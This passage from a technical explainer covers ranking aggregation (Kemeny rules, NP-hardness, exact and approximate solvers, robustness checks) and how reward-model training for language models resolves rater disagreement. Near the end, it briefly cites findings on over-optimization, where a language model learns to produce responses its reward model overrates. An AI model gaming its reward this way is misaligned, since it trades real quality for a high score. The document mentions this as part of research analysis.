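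| Output | Constant weights | Weight of 1/size |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | a, b, c, d | c, a, b, d |
| Single winner | a and b tie with 5 | a with 2.5 |
| Best pair | b and c with 7 | a and c with 2.67 |

Under constant weights, the ranking starts with a and b, which also have the highest individual scores, but the best pair is b and c. Comparisons between the two members of a pair don't count for that pair. Together a and b win ten comparisons, of which four are between a and b, leaving six, while b and c win nine, of which two are between b and c, leaving seven.

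Under 1/size, c is first in the ranking, but a is the winner. Raters 4 and 5 each put their whole weight on a over b, which gives a 2 of its 2.5 points. The winner rule doesn't subtract anything for a's loss to c.

The shortlist rule thus favors alternatives that raters seldom compared with one another. If raters seldom compared them only because the software rarely showed them together, that is a poor reason to prefer them. One remedy is to subtract the number of comparisons that outsiders win against members. Comparisons inside the set then cancel, since each is a win for one member and a loss for another. The best k alternatives are therefore those with the most wins minus losses. However, the modified rule is no longer a weight rule, so the theorems about majorities and pacts don't automatically apply to it.

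### Which outputs are hard to compute

Finding a single winner takes one pass through the ballots. Finding a shortlist whose length k is fixed in advance takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. The simplest method tries every possible shortlist, which is easy for 3 out of 20 (1,140 shortlists) but much harder for 10 out of 50 (about 10 billion).

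If k can grow with the number of alternatives, choosing the best set is NP-hard on incomplete ballots. The proof uses a network in which every node has the same number of links. The nodes are the alternatives, and for each link, one rater prefers the first node and another prefers the second. Every alternative then wins equally often, so the ideal set of k has no links between its members. Deciding whether such a set exists is a standard NP-complete problem. The version that subtracts losses avoids this difficulty because it only requires sorting the alternatives by net score.

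*Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) proves that a Kemeny-type rule that sorts alternatives into three or more quality tiers is NP-hard to compute, even when every rater submits a complete ranking.

For full rankings, the basic problem is to decide whether any ranking scores at least a given number. This problem is in NP because a ranking's score is quick to check. It is also NP-complete, so a method that solved every case quickly would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

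Terzopoulou and Endriss study the related problem of whether at least one best ranking puts a above b. They show that, for every weight function, this problem is complete for the class "polynomial time with parallel access to an NP oracle", meaning that it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. An NP oracle is an imagined service that instantly answers questions in NP, and parallel access means that it accepts only one batch of them. For the five raters under constant weights, the batch could contain two questions for each possible score from 0 to 15: one is whether any ranking reaches that score, and the other is whether any ranking with c above a does. The highest score that any ranking reaches is 11, but rankings with c above a reach at most 10, so no best ranking puts c above a.

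Three complete rankings are enough to make the problem hard. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) proved this, and Madarasi proved it independently in the same month, after the question had been open for 25 years. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found Peters's proof in roughly four hours, starting from its earlier proof for five voters. Peters and Claude models then formalized the correctness of the three-voter proof in the proof language Lean. Madarasi also proved that deciding whether a can come before b is as hard with three rankings as in the general case. With two complete rankings, the problem is easy because each is itself a best ranking.

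With incomplete ballots, the problem is hard even with two raters. The underlying task is to break all the cycles in a diagram of arrows by removing as few arrows as possible. Hardness proofs for complete rankings need extra raters to cancel out the comparisons that aren't in the diagram. *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* (2018) notes that the standard construction uses two voters per arrow for complete rankings but only one if voters may leave candidates out. But two raters can cover the whole diagram. If the alternatives are numbered in any order, one rater can report every arrow that leads to a higher number and the other every arrow that leads to a lower number. Neither ballot contains a cycle, but together they can produce any diagram. Adding unrelated pairs to the smaller ballot makes the ballots the same size, so the argument works for every weight function.

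Madarasi identifies an easy case for complete rankings, in which more than two thirds of the raters agree on the order of each pair. The majorities then contain no cycle, and their order is the only best ranking. If the guaranteed agreement is two thirds or less, the problem is hard. No such threshold helps with incomplete ballots, because even unanimous majorities can form a cycle.

### Exact methods

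These results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are small enough to solve exactly. As an earlier section explained, groups of alternatives that no majority cycle connects can be ranked separately. The difficulty of computing the ranking therefore depends more on the size of the largest group than on the total number of alternatives.

Dynamic programming works well for groups of up to about twenty members. It finds the best order for small sets first and uses those results to order larger sets, since the best order within a set depends only on comparisons between its members. If x comes last in a set, the others should be in their own best order, and x adds to the total the weight of the comparisons that put the others above x. For every set, the program tries each member in last place and keeps the order with the highest total.

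For a, b and c in the running example, under constant weights, the totals are:

- With c last, the best order of a and b scores 3, and a over c and b over c add 3, which makes 6.
- With b last, the best order of a and c scores 2, and a over b adds 3, which makes 5.
- With a last, the best order of b and c scores 2, and b over a and c over a add 3, which makes 5.

So a, b, c is the best order of these three. Putting d last adds 5, for a total of 11, and no other choice for last place does as well.

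A dynamic program over subsets of the n alternatives takes time proportional to n2ⁿ. Twenty alternatives have about a million subsets, compared with more than two quintillion rankings. Each additional alternative doubles the number of subsets, so thirty alternatives have about a billion. In tests by Liu and colleagues for *Close and Sort*, a dynamic program took 0.44 seconds for 18 alternatives.

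Larger groups usually call for integer programming. For every ordered pair of alternatives, let c(x, y) be 1 if the ranking puts x above y and 0 otherwise, and let W(x, y) be the total weight of the comparisons for x over y. The task is to

maximize Σ W(x, y) × c(x, y)

subject to

c(x, y) + c(y, x) = 1 for every pair

c(x, y) + c(y, z) + c(z, x) ≥ 1 for every ordered triple of different alternatives

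The first constraint puts every pair in exactly one order. The second excludes cycles of three, and since every pair has an order, this excludes longer cycles too. The ballots affect only the numbers W, so the same program works for incomplete rankings and any choice of weights. A pair that nobody compared has a weight of zero in both directions.

There are eight different triangle constraints with four alternatives and 323,400 with 100. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) reports that commercial solvers become slow and unpredictable at around 100 alternatives unless the order of some pairs is fixed first.

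### Settling pairs in advance

If raters give complete rankings of n alternatives and a share of more than 1 − 1/n of them rank one alternative above another, every best ranking must do the same. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (Phung and Hamel, 2023) proves this. The threshold is 75% for four alternatives and 95% for twenty.

The proof relies on every rater having ranked everything. On incomplete ballots, even unanimity isn't enough, as an earlier example showed.

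A more powerful test uses only the margins, so it also works for incomplete ballots. Suppose the majority prefers x to y, but a ranking puts y above x, with a set of alternatives Z between them. Moving y to just below x gains the margin of x over y but loses the margins of y over the alternatives in Z. Moving x to just above y gains the same margin but loses the margins of the alternatives in Z over x. If either move improves the score, the original ranking isn't optimal.

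The 2025 paper by Phung and Hamel turns this into a test. Every best ranking puts x above y if, for some number α between 0 and 1,

margin(x, y) > Σ max(0, α × margin(y, z) + (1 − α) × margin(z, x))

where the sum covers every alternative z that could still lie between y and x. The right side limits the weighted average cost of the two repairs. If the gain is larger than this average, it must be larger than the cost of at least one of them. Each pair that passes the test, together with the pairs it implies, reduces the number of alternatives that could lie between others, so it is worth repeating the test.

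In the running example, this test gives the complete ranking a, b, c, d without any search. To test b over c, which has a margin of 2, we start from a ranking with c above b. Moving c down could lose 3 (1 for c over a and 2 for c over d), and moving b up could lose 2 (for a over b). Neither loss is less than the gain of 2. With α = 1/2, however, a contributes 1.5 to the average loss and d contributes 0, because b and c have the same margin over d. The average loss is therefore at most 1.5, so b must be above c. The test also places a above b and c above d.

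For larger problems, Phung and Hamel generated complete rankings of 100 candidates from 5 to 20 voters. On moderately noisy data, settling pairs in advance was on average 100 to 600 times as fast as a commercial solver that used its own shortcuts and a simpler division into groups. On nearly random votes, even the stronger version of the method was only about 1.5 to 6 times as fast.

With 500 candidates and 10 voters, the test settled 99.2% of pairs at one moderate noise level, and the largest remaining group averaged 58 candidates instead of 206. At the highest noise level, it settled 94% of pairs, but the largest group contained almost all 500 candidates, so a high share of settled pairs doesn't guarantee an easy problem. These experiments used complete rankings, and sparse ballots may behave differently.

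### Simple approximations

When a group is too large for exact methods, the analyst can use a simpler rule and accept some extra disagreement. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, list guarantees for several such rules. On complete rankings, ordering the alternatives by the number of rivals they beat gives at most four times the smallest possible total disagreement. For more general weighted data, it gives at most nine times. Ordering them by the total weight of the comparisons they lose, from lowest to highest, gives at most five times, although counting beaten rivals tends to do better in practice. Their new methods can also keep pairs in an order known beforehand, such as a correct answer above an incorrect one. On complete rankings, one of these methods gives at most four times the smallest total disagreement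 possible with those pairs fixed.

The guarantees for weighted data assume that the two weights for each pair add up to 1. An analyst can rescale the margins from incomplete ballots to fit this format, but every pair that nobody compared then adds half a disagreement to the score of every ranking. If most pairs are missing, this inflates the total so much that a limit of five or nine times it is hardly useful.

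### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, look for a good ranking by adjusting numerical ratings, as one would when training a neural network. Each alternative x gets a rating θₓ, and sorting the ratings gives the ranking. Every reported comparison of x over y adds a penalty of

1 / (1 + e^((θₓ − θᵧ)/τ))

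The penalty is close to 0 if x has a much higher rating than y, and close to 1 if y has a much higher rating than x. So if all the ratings are far apart, the total penalty is close to the number of comparisons that the ranking contradicts. Unlike a count, the total changes smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it. Only reported comparisons add a penalty, so the method accepts incomplete ballots directly.

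The temperature τ controls how closely the penalty resembles a count. When τ is very high, the total penalty depends almost entirely on each alternative's wins minus losses, so the method behaves like a version of Borda.

Lanctot and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, the ratings with the smallest total penalty give it the highest rating allowed. But gradient descent can get stuck before it reaches those ratings. On PrefLib, a public archive of preference data, the method put an existing Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the number of alternatives, when there were at most 500, and in 56% of cases when there were more.

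On 865 PrefLib datasets with at most ten alternatives, Lanctot and colleagues also compared the results with the exact Kemeny ranking. On average, between 0 and 4.3% of pairs were in the opposite order, depending on the number of alternatives. The highest average, for six alternatives, amounts to about two thirds of a pair. The results are very close to the exact ranking, but an exact program can handle ten alternatives almost instantly. There is no such comparison for the larger problems where an approximation would be useful.

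The evidence on missing data is more relevant to incomplete ballots. In simulated tournaments with 20 players, four per game, the method came closer to the true ranking than Elo ratings and several voting rules did when at least 59% of pairs had never met. When the simulation chose players for each game at random instead of matching them by skill, the method was already ahead at 38%.

A test on the board game Diplomacy used 31,049 games among 52,958 players. On held-out games, the method's ranking misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each game, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and the best voting rule tested. A random ranking would misorder 10.5 on average. The advantage over Elo is small, but no ranking could be expected to predict games well from data this sparse.

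*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the method to rank game-playing programs, with each of 19 or 360 games acting as a voter. *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology* (2025) mentions the inconvenience of having to rerun the optimization whenever the set of alternatives changes.

A successor, *Differential Voting* (2026), avoids this by training a reward model to compute the ratings, using a "soft Kemeny" loss. The model can also rate responses that were not in the training data. As the temperature approaches zero, the ranking approaches the best one that the model can represent. If the model can't represent a Kemeny ranking, lowering the temperature won't produce one.

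### Sorting by angle

CloseSort, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, is exact under much narrower conditions. It starts from the log-odds, for every pair of items, that one should come before the other. The aim is to find the ranking with the largest sum of these log-odds, taking each pair in the order the ranking gives it.

The method works if each item can be represented by an arrow (x, y) in the plane so that the log-odds of item i over item j equal

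xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

Mathematicians call such a table of log-odds "rank two". Laying the arrows end to end in the order of a ranking, then adding one that leads back to the start, traces a closed polygon. The ranking's score is twice the polygon's signed area, which is largest when the arrows are sorted by angle. So the program adds the closing arrow, sorts all the arrows counterclockwise, and reads the ranking in that order, starting just after the closing arrow.

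Liu and colleagues give an example with A = (4, −3), B = (1, 3), C = (−3, −4) and D = (0, 2). The log-odds are 15 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 25 for C over A, which form a cycle. The closing arrow is (−2, 2), and the other arrows follow it counterclockwise in the order C, A, B, D. This order is the best ranking, found without a search despite the cycle.

Real log-odds rarely fit this pattern exactly, so the program uses the closest table that does. Liu and colleagues tested it on the data from an earlier section, in which language models judged seven systems at a time. They measured regret, which is how far a ranking's score falls short of the best possible score, divided by the total size of the log-odds. On data with cycles, the average regret was 0.055 for CloseSort and 0.099 for Borda. CloseSort's advantage over Copeland was smaller, at 0.016. On data without cycles, Copeland and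 Schulze did better than CloseSort, and Copeland did very slightly better over all the data.

For seven systems, exact dynamic programming takes a fraction of a millisecond, so there is little reason to accept any regret. CloseSort is probably more useful for much longer lists, if the two-number model fits them. For 18 items, it was about 8,400 times as fast as dynamic programming, but only if the arrows were already known.

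CloseSort also needs a comparison for every pair, because its area formula includes all of them and no longer matches the goal when some are missing. Filling the gaps with zeros would treat missing comparisons as evidence of an even split and distort the arrows.

Even with complete data, log-odds can give surprising weights when some pairs have more votes than others. With the small-sample correction that Liu and colleagues use, a 2 to 0 majority has log-odds of 1.61 and a 20 to 10 majority has 0.67. The constant-weight rule uses the margins, 2 and 10, so it gives the second majority much more weight.

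### Checks before trusting a ranking

A program will return a complete ranking even when the data can't support one. If one rater reports only a over b and another only c over d, six rankings tie for best. Software that breaks ties alphabetically will return a, b, c, d, which places a above d although no comparison supports that order. The first step is therefore to check whether the comparisons connect all the alternatives. If they form separate parts, the order between the parts is arbitrary, and each part should have its own ranking until someone collects comparisons that link them.

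A single link may not be enough to determine one ranking. If a third rater compares b with c and prefers b, only the ranking a, b, c, d remains. If that rater prefers c, five rankings still tie.

Several rankings can also tie for best when every rater ranks every candidate. In an example from Phung and Hamel's 2025 paper, four complete rankings of eight candidates produce eight rankings tied for best, and one candidate comes anywhere from first to fourth in them. Publishing only one of the eight would be misleading. It would be better to report the order they all share and mark the rest as tied.

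To find ties, one can add a constraint to the integer program that excludes the ranking just found and solve it again. If the new ranking has the same score, there is more than one best ranking. Otherwise, the difference in score is the gap to the runner-up. For the five raters under constant weights, the gap is only 1 and all three runners-up put b or c first, so the evidence for ranking a first is very weak.

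Some parts of a ranking can be much firmer than others. Requiring c to be above a lowers the best score from 11 to 10, but requiring d to be above b lowers it to 8.

Another check is to remove each rater in turn and compute the result again:

| Rater removed | Constant weights | Weight of 1/size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, c, d, a | c, a, b, d and c, d, a, b tie |
| 2 | a, b, c, d | c, a, b, d |
| 3 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
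| 4 or 5 | a, b, c, d; b, c, a, d; and b, c, d, a tie | c, a, b, d |

Under constant weights, removing rater 5, who reported a single comparison, reduces the margin of a over b to 1. The margin of c over a is also 1, so an optimal ranking can reverse either preference, and three rankings tie. Removing rater 1 instead moves a from first place to last. Under 1/size weights, c stays in first place unless rater 3 is removed.

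If the gap to the runner-up is large enough, this check is unnecessary. Removing a rater changes the difference between two rankings' scores by no more than that rater's total weight. Under 1/size this total is always 1, so if the gap is greater than 1, removing any one rater leaves the best ranking unchanged. Under constant weights, the gap has to be greater than the size of the largest ballot, which is a much stricter condition when some raters rank everything.

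For large datasets, removing raters one at a time may miss small groups of votes that together affect the result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) develops a fast approximate search for such votes on leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model. Under the constant-weight rule, the gap equals the smallest number of comparisons whose removal would let another ranking tie for best, which is one for the five raters.

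## Combining preferences over the outputs of language models

Many comparisons of language-model responses become training data. A reward model learns to predict which responses raters prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This process has to resolve disagreements among raters, though it does so without computing a Kemeny ranking.

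### Two responses per prompt

In many datasets, raters see two responses to each prompt, and no ballot compares either response with a third. Each pair is therefore independent. Terzopoulou and Endriss don't discuss training data, so what follows is a derivation from their theorems.

Such data can't contain a majority cycle, and restricted majoritarianism requires the result to follow the majority on every prompt. The constant-weight rule does this, but a rule that weights each ballot by 1/size may not. Suppose two raters who have labeled 600 prompts each prefer a on some prompt, and a third who has labeled 200 prefers b. If a ballot contains everything a rater has labeled, a gets a total weight of 2/600 and b gets 1/200, so b wins because the raters who prefer a have labeled more prompts.

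This happens only if the analyst pools each rater's labels across prompts. If every prompt is a separate vote, each ballot contains one pair and all weight rules give the same result. The main argument for pooling with 1/size weights is that it discourages raters from trading votes across prompts, but paid annotators who work separately can hardly do this anyway.

When only one rater labels each prompt, weights can't, in theory, change the order of any pair. They do matter once someone trains a reward model on the labels, because the model uses the same parameters to score every response. So giving one rater's labels less weight can change the scores on prompts that rater never saw.

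### Four or more responses per prompt

When raters rank four responses to a prompt, none of the pairs are independent, and the majority preferences can form cycles. The choice of weights still makes no difference within a prompt if every rater ranks all the responses.

The weighting of comparisons affects how much each prompt influences the reward model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that developers often split rankings into pairs before training. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so with equal weights the longer ranking has six times the influence. Dividing each comparison's weight by the number of pairs in its ranking removes this difference, and is the same as applying the equal-and-even-weight rule with each ranking as a separate ballot.

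Splitting rankings into anonymous pairs also discards information. If each rater makes one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, since both produce a 50–50 vote. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the data, two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out how common each set of preferences is. This works only if the dataset records which comparisons came from the same rater.

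### Why Bradley–Terry training follows Borda

Standard training fits a Bradley–Terry model to the raters' choices. In an idealized case, this ranks responses by their Borda scores.

Take a single prompt. Let D(y) be the probability of drawing response y for a comparison, and let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, with P(y, y) = 1/2. Assume that these shares are known exactly and that each response can have any reward r(y). Training then minimizes

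L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum covers all ordered pairs and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The Borda score becomes

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) P(y, z)

with the sum over z. This is the probability that a random rater prefers y to a randomly drawn response. If raters rank everything and all responses are equally likely to be drawn, it gives the same order as the usual Borda score.

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. Consider how the loss changes when r(y) rises slightly. For each z, the two terms that compare y with z together change at the rate

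D(y) D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

At the minimum these rates must sum to zero over all z, which gives

Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

The left side is the model's predicted average win rate for y. This rate is the same increasing function of reward for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who studied tournament results.

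Bradley–Terry training therefore shares the Borda rule's weaknesses. In the earlier example where three raters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, the Borda winner is b, although a is the Condorcet winner. If a and b are equally likely to be drawn, b gets the highest reward only when c makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

So the winner depends partly on which responses the language model happened to generate. If it wrote many near-copies of c, b could overtake a without any rater changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses closest to it. Near-copies then share the weight of one region. However, the result depends on how one measures the distance between responses.

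The Borda rule favors responses that do fairly well against all the others. Halpern and colleagues cite the classic objection that the rule can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some raters love and others dislike.

### Pooled labels and majority labels

The theorem doesn't fully apply to the five raters in the running example, because they compared some pairs more often than others. The fitted model still predicts the right total number of wins for each response, but a higher win rate no longer guarantees a higher reward. Fitting the model to their 15 comparisons gives the order b, a, c, d, although c won a slightly larger share of its comparisons (4 of 7, or 57%) than a did (5 of 9, or 56%). Response a faced stronger competition, since four of its nine comparisons were against b.

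Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training. P(y, z) then becomes 1 or 0, so the Borda rule becomes the Copeland rule, which scores a response only by how many other responses it beats.

| Method | Result for the five raters |
|---|---|
| Kemeny, constant weights | a, b, c, d |
| Kemeny, weight of 1/size | c, a, b, d |
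| Bradley–Terry on pooled labels | b, a, c, d |
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels | b and c tie, then a, then d |

(The last row uses one label per pair and counts the tie between a and d as half a win for each.)

Training on majority labels ranks a Condorcet winner first, which training on pooled labels may not do, but it treats a 3 to 2 vote like a 5 to 0 vote. It can also leave the best fit undefined, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move farther apart. *Differential Voting* points this out for a single pair with unanimous labels, and the same happens to a whole set of responses when their majority labels contain no cycle. Training then needs a penalty on large scores or a rule for when to stop.

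The paper's soft Kemeny loss, mentioned in the previous section, caps the penalty for a wrongly ordered pair at 1, while the Bradley–Terry penalty grows without limit. In simulations with five to nine alternatives, the soft Kemeny loss produced rankings closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. These simulations used artificial preferences and a separate score for each alternative, so they provide little evidence about training a large reward model. A drawback of the cap is that a pair that starts far out of order produces almost no correction.

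Further training of the language model can magnify small differences in reward. In the standard idealized form, the new probability of a response is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(βr)

where β controls how strongly the training follows the reward. For the five raters, pooled labels give b a reward about 0.18 higher than a's. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of b over a by 1.2. With β = 20, it multiplies them by about 40. A close result among the raters can therefore become almost certain in the model's output.

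### What a single score cannot represent

A single score can't represent a majority cycle, because each response would need a higher score than the next, and the last a higher score than the first. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that when there is no cycle and no pair is tied, some reward function gives scores that agree with every majority.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, each with two thirds of the votes. To match these votes, each response's score would have to exceed the next one's by log 2. The differences around the cycle would then add up to 3 log 2, but they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, as if the votes on every pair were evenly split.

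Real reward models calculate scores from features, the numbers that represent each response, so two responses with identical features must get the same score. Dong and colleagues split a reward's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and the second from preferences that no single score can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by revealing preference cycles that coarser features had hidden.

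In their three-response example, however, richer features move the loss from one part to the other without changing the lowest possible total. More generally, a reward need not depend on extra features, so adding them can't raise the lowest loss achievable with unlimited data unless something else restricts the reward. In tests on simulated and real preferences, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest loss at an intermediate number of features. This probably reflects such restrictions or the limits of the data and training.

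### Linear rewards can reverse unanimous preferences

With complete rankings and a score that can be set independently for each response, Bradley–Terry training always respects unanimous preferences. This can fail when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of a response's features. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that for any of the usual convex losses, the best linear reward can reverse a preference that all raters share. It can also contradict majority preferences that contain no cycle.

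Hollender and Kraiczy illustrate the problem using one rater and three responses. In the following version with specific numbers, each response has two features, and the rater's score is the second feature plus half the first. The reward's two weights must form a vector of length 1.

| Response | Features | Rater's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
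| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The rater prefers c to b, but the fitted reward puts b above c. Response a lies far from the other two, so separating it from them with a large weight on the first feature reduces the loss most. The comparison between b and c has little influence because they are close together. With several raters, disagreements can limit the weights in a similar way, because large weights increase the loss when the reward contradicts some of the raters.

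Ge and colleagues also proved that no rule can always respect unanimity if it must return a linear reward and uses only the majority's preference on each pair. Their own rule uses the unanimous preferences as well. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the first remaining response in Copeland order that a linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. This requires some linear reward to respect all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues ensure that one does by assuming that each rater's ranking comes from a linear score.

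More flexible rewards don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the failure extends from linear and polynomial rewards to small neural networks with one hidden layer, for any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on the parameters. They also showed that a fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally and all have the same length, provided at least two raters have different preferences. It can still contradict a majority. Real responses are unlikely to cover feature space so evenly, but a developer could get closer by choosing which pairs to compare.

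Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the raters. With only two or three principles, one response will often be better on all of them, whereas unanimity may seem too rare to matter when many people vote. If one response is better on every principle, a reward that scores the other higher would be hard to defend.

### Fitting a linear reward to the majorities

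*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, published in October 2026 by Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, describes a way to keep more of these preferences:

1. List the unanimous pairs and all other pairs with a strict majority.
2. If the majorities form a cycle, sort the responses by their number of majority defeats, fewest first, and delete every majority that contradicts this order.
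3. Fit a linear reward plus a separate correction for each response, called slack, so that the preferred response in every remaining pair leads by at least a small margin. Keep the total slack low, and penalize the linear part for pairs it doesn't order correctly by itself.
4. Discard the slack and use only the linear part to score new responses.

On complete rankings, the second step never deletes a unanimous pair. If every rater prefers a to b, any response that beats a by a majority also beats b, and a also beats b. So b has more defeats than a and comes later in the order.

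The second step can still overrule more majorities than necessary. In a cycle of a over b, b over c and c over a, each response has one defeat, so the result depends on how the tie is broken. The order a, b, c overrules one majority, while a, c, b overrules two. The Kemeny ranking would avoid this, and when every rater ranks all the responses, it also preserves any preference they all share.

Slack is necessary because linear rewards can't produce every order. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can only rank them from highest to lowest or from lowest to highest by that feature. Slack makes the other four orders possible, but it works like a memorized correction, so a new response has none. The third step therefore also penalizes errors made by the linear part alone.

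The researchers tested the method on 2,710 elections from a study of deliberation, in each of which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each run sampled 500 elections and represented the 2,000 statements by 768 features each. The table gives the share of pairs that the linear part put in the wrong order, out of those that remained after the second step:

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majorities |
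|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, with a penalty for linear errors | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Slack only | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

The new method was also faster, taking about 12 minutes compared with 50 for Bradley–Terry. In simulations with 11 voters and 50 candidates, it made the fewest errors at every level of disagreement tested.

The 1.39% measures how well the reward fits the elections it was trained on, and the researchers report no test on other elections. Ranking four statements correctly requires only three differences in score to have the right sign. If the features are varied enough, a linear reward with 768 features can therefore perfectly fit any 256 elections (256 × 3 = 768), however people voted. Each run contained only about twice that many elections.

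The results with fewer features fit this explanation. With 150 features, the error rates were 23.48% for the new method and 25.71% for Bradley–Terry, but the new method reversed more unanimous pairs (9.26% against 8.34%). With 500 features, the new method had a larger lead overall (13.31% against 20.50%) but again did worse on unanimous pairs.

The comparison also favors the new method because it optimizes directly for the measured pairs, while Bradley–Terry is fitted to the number of people who voted each way. The Bradley–Terry fit was limited to 100 optimization steps, which may have been too few to reach its best fit.

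This study didn't include training a language model on the resulting reward, so it can't show whether the model's responses would improve. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would. It compares several sources of reward for training Qwen3-8B, a small open language model. One was a reward model that predicted preferences very well, with 86.4% accuracy on RewardBench 2. The language model trained on it averaged 59.7% on twelve tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, the lowest result in the comparison. Training with a small judge that followed written criteria, which the language model learned to generate during training, gave 69.3%.

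Li and colleagues relate this gap to earlier findings on over-optimization, where a language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. A linear reward could reproduce nearly all the majority preferences in a dataset and still be over-optimized, because training leads the language model to write responses unlike those the raters saw.

### Keeping a cycle as a mix of responses

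Any ranking must contradict at least one preference in a cycle, but a language model can give different responses to the same prompt. Nash learning from human feedback makes use of this by training the model to do well in direct comparisons with any competing model. This requires estimates of how often people prefer one response to another, but not a single score for each response.

With a fixed list of responses and no other restrictions, the result is a maximal lottery. Write M(y, z) for the margin of y over z. A lottery gives each response y a probability p(y), and it is maximal if

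Σ p(y) M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every response z

where the sum is over y. On average, then, no response beats one drawn from the lottery.

In the running example, the maximal lottery gives each member of the cycle a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, and d gets none:

| Margins used | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, constant weights | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Differences in vote share | 55% | 18% | 27% |
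| Weights of 1/size | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The definition that Halpern and colleagues use corresponds to the second row. A lottery avoids choosing a single winner, but its probabilities still depend heavily on how one weights the raters.

They can also respond strangely to votes. Suppose a sixth rater reports only a over b. With constant weights, that margin rises from 2 to 3 and the probabilities become 33% for a, 17% for b and 50% for c. The new vote for a makes a less likely and c more likely, even though the rater didn't rank c. Raters who understood this might have a reason to misreport their preferences.

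If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it, even if other responses form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that, when no pairs are tied, the solution is a single response only if that response is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, at least three responses have a positive probability. Spreading the probability protects minorities only when no response beats all the others, though the paper presents it as a way to preserve minority preferences. If 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, the other gets no probability.

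With three raters, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks roughly as 1/√n as the number of responses n grows, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves it. This result uses the same models of random rankings as the theorem about cycles, so it may not apply to responses that clearly differ in quality.

Nash learning also has an advantage when raters differ in how much they care. Suppose each rater's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and colleagues on the worst-case ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the average a method achieves. For large η, this ratio is at least about η under standard reward training without other restrictions, and at most about η/2 under Nash learning.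 No other method can guarantee a lower ratio from the same anonymous comparisons.

Nobody can list every possible response, so Nash learning trains a model against versions of itself. A penalty usually keeps the trained model close to the original, so the result may differ from the exact lottery. Mixing responses makes sense for questions of taste. But if the raters are judging which of three factual answers is correct, their cycle reflects error, and giving different answers to different users doesn't help.

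### Averaging scores or counting votes

Developers who use several reward models can average their scores or treat each model as a rater. The difference can matter even with two responses:

| Reward model | Score of a | Score of b | Implied probability that a is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |

Output a has the higher average score, 1.8 to 0.73, but b wins the vote, 2 to 1. If each percentage is an accurate estimate of the chance that a is better and the models' errors are independent, averaging gives the right answer. In a Bradley–Terry model, a difference in scores is a log-odds, so the three differences add up to 4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 3.2, or a 96% chance that a is better.

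But model 1 may simply produce larger numbers. Its scores are then a poor measure of its confidence, and averaging lets it override the other two models. The developer can check this on comparisons with known answers by testing whether the model is right 98% of the time when its scores differ by 4. If it isn't, the developer can rescale the scores before averaging. Without such data, voting is safer because the scale of a model's scores doesn't affect its vote.

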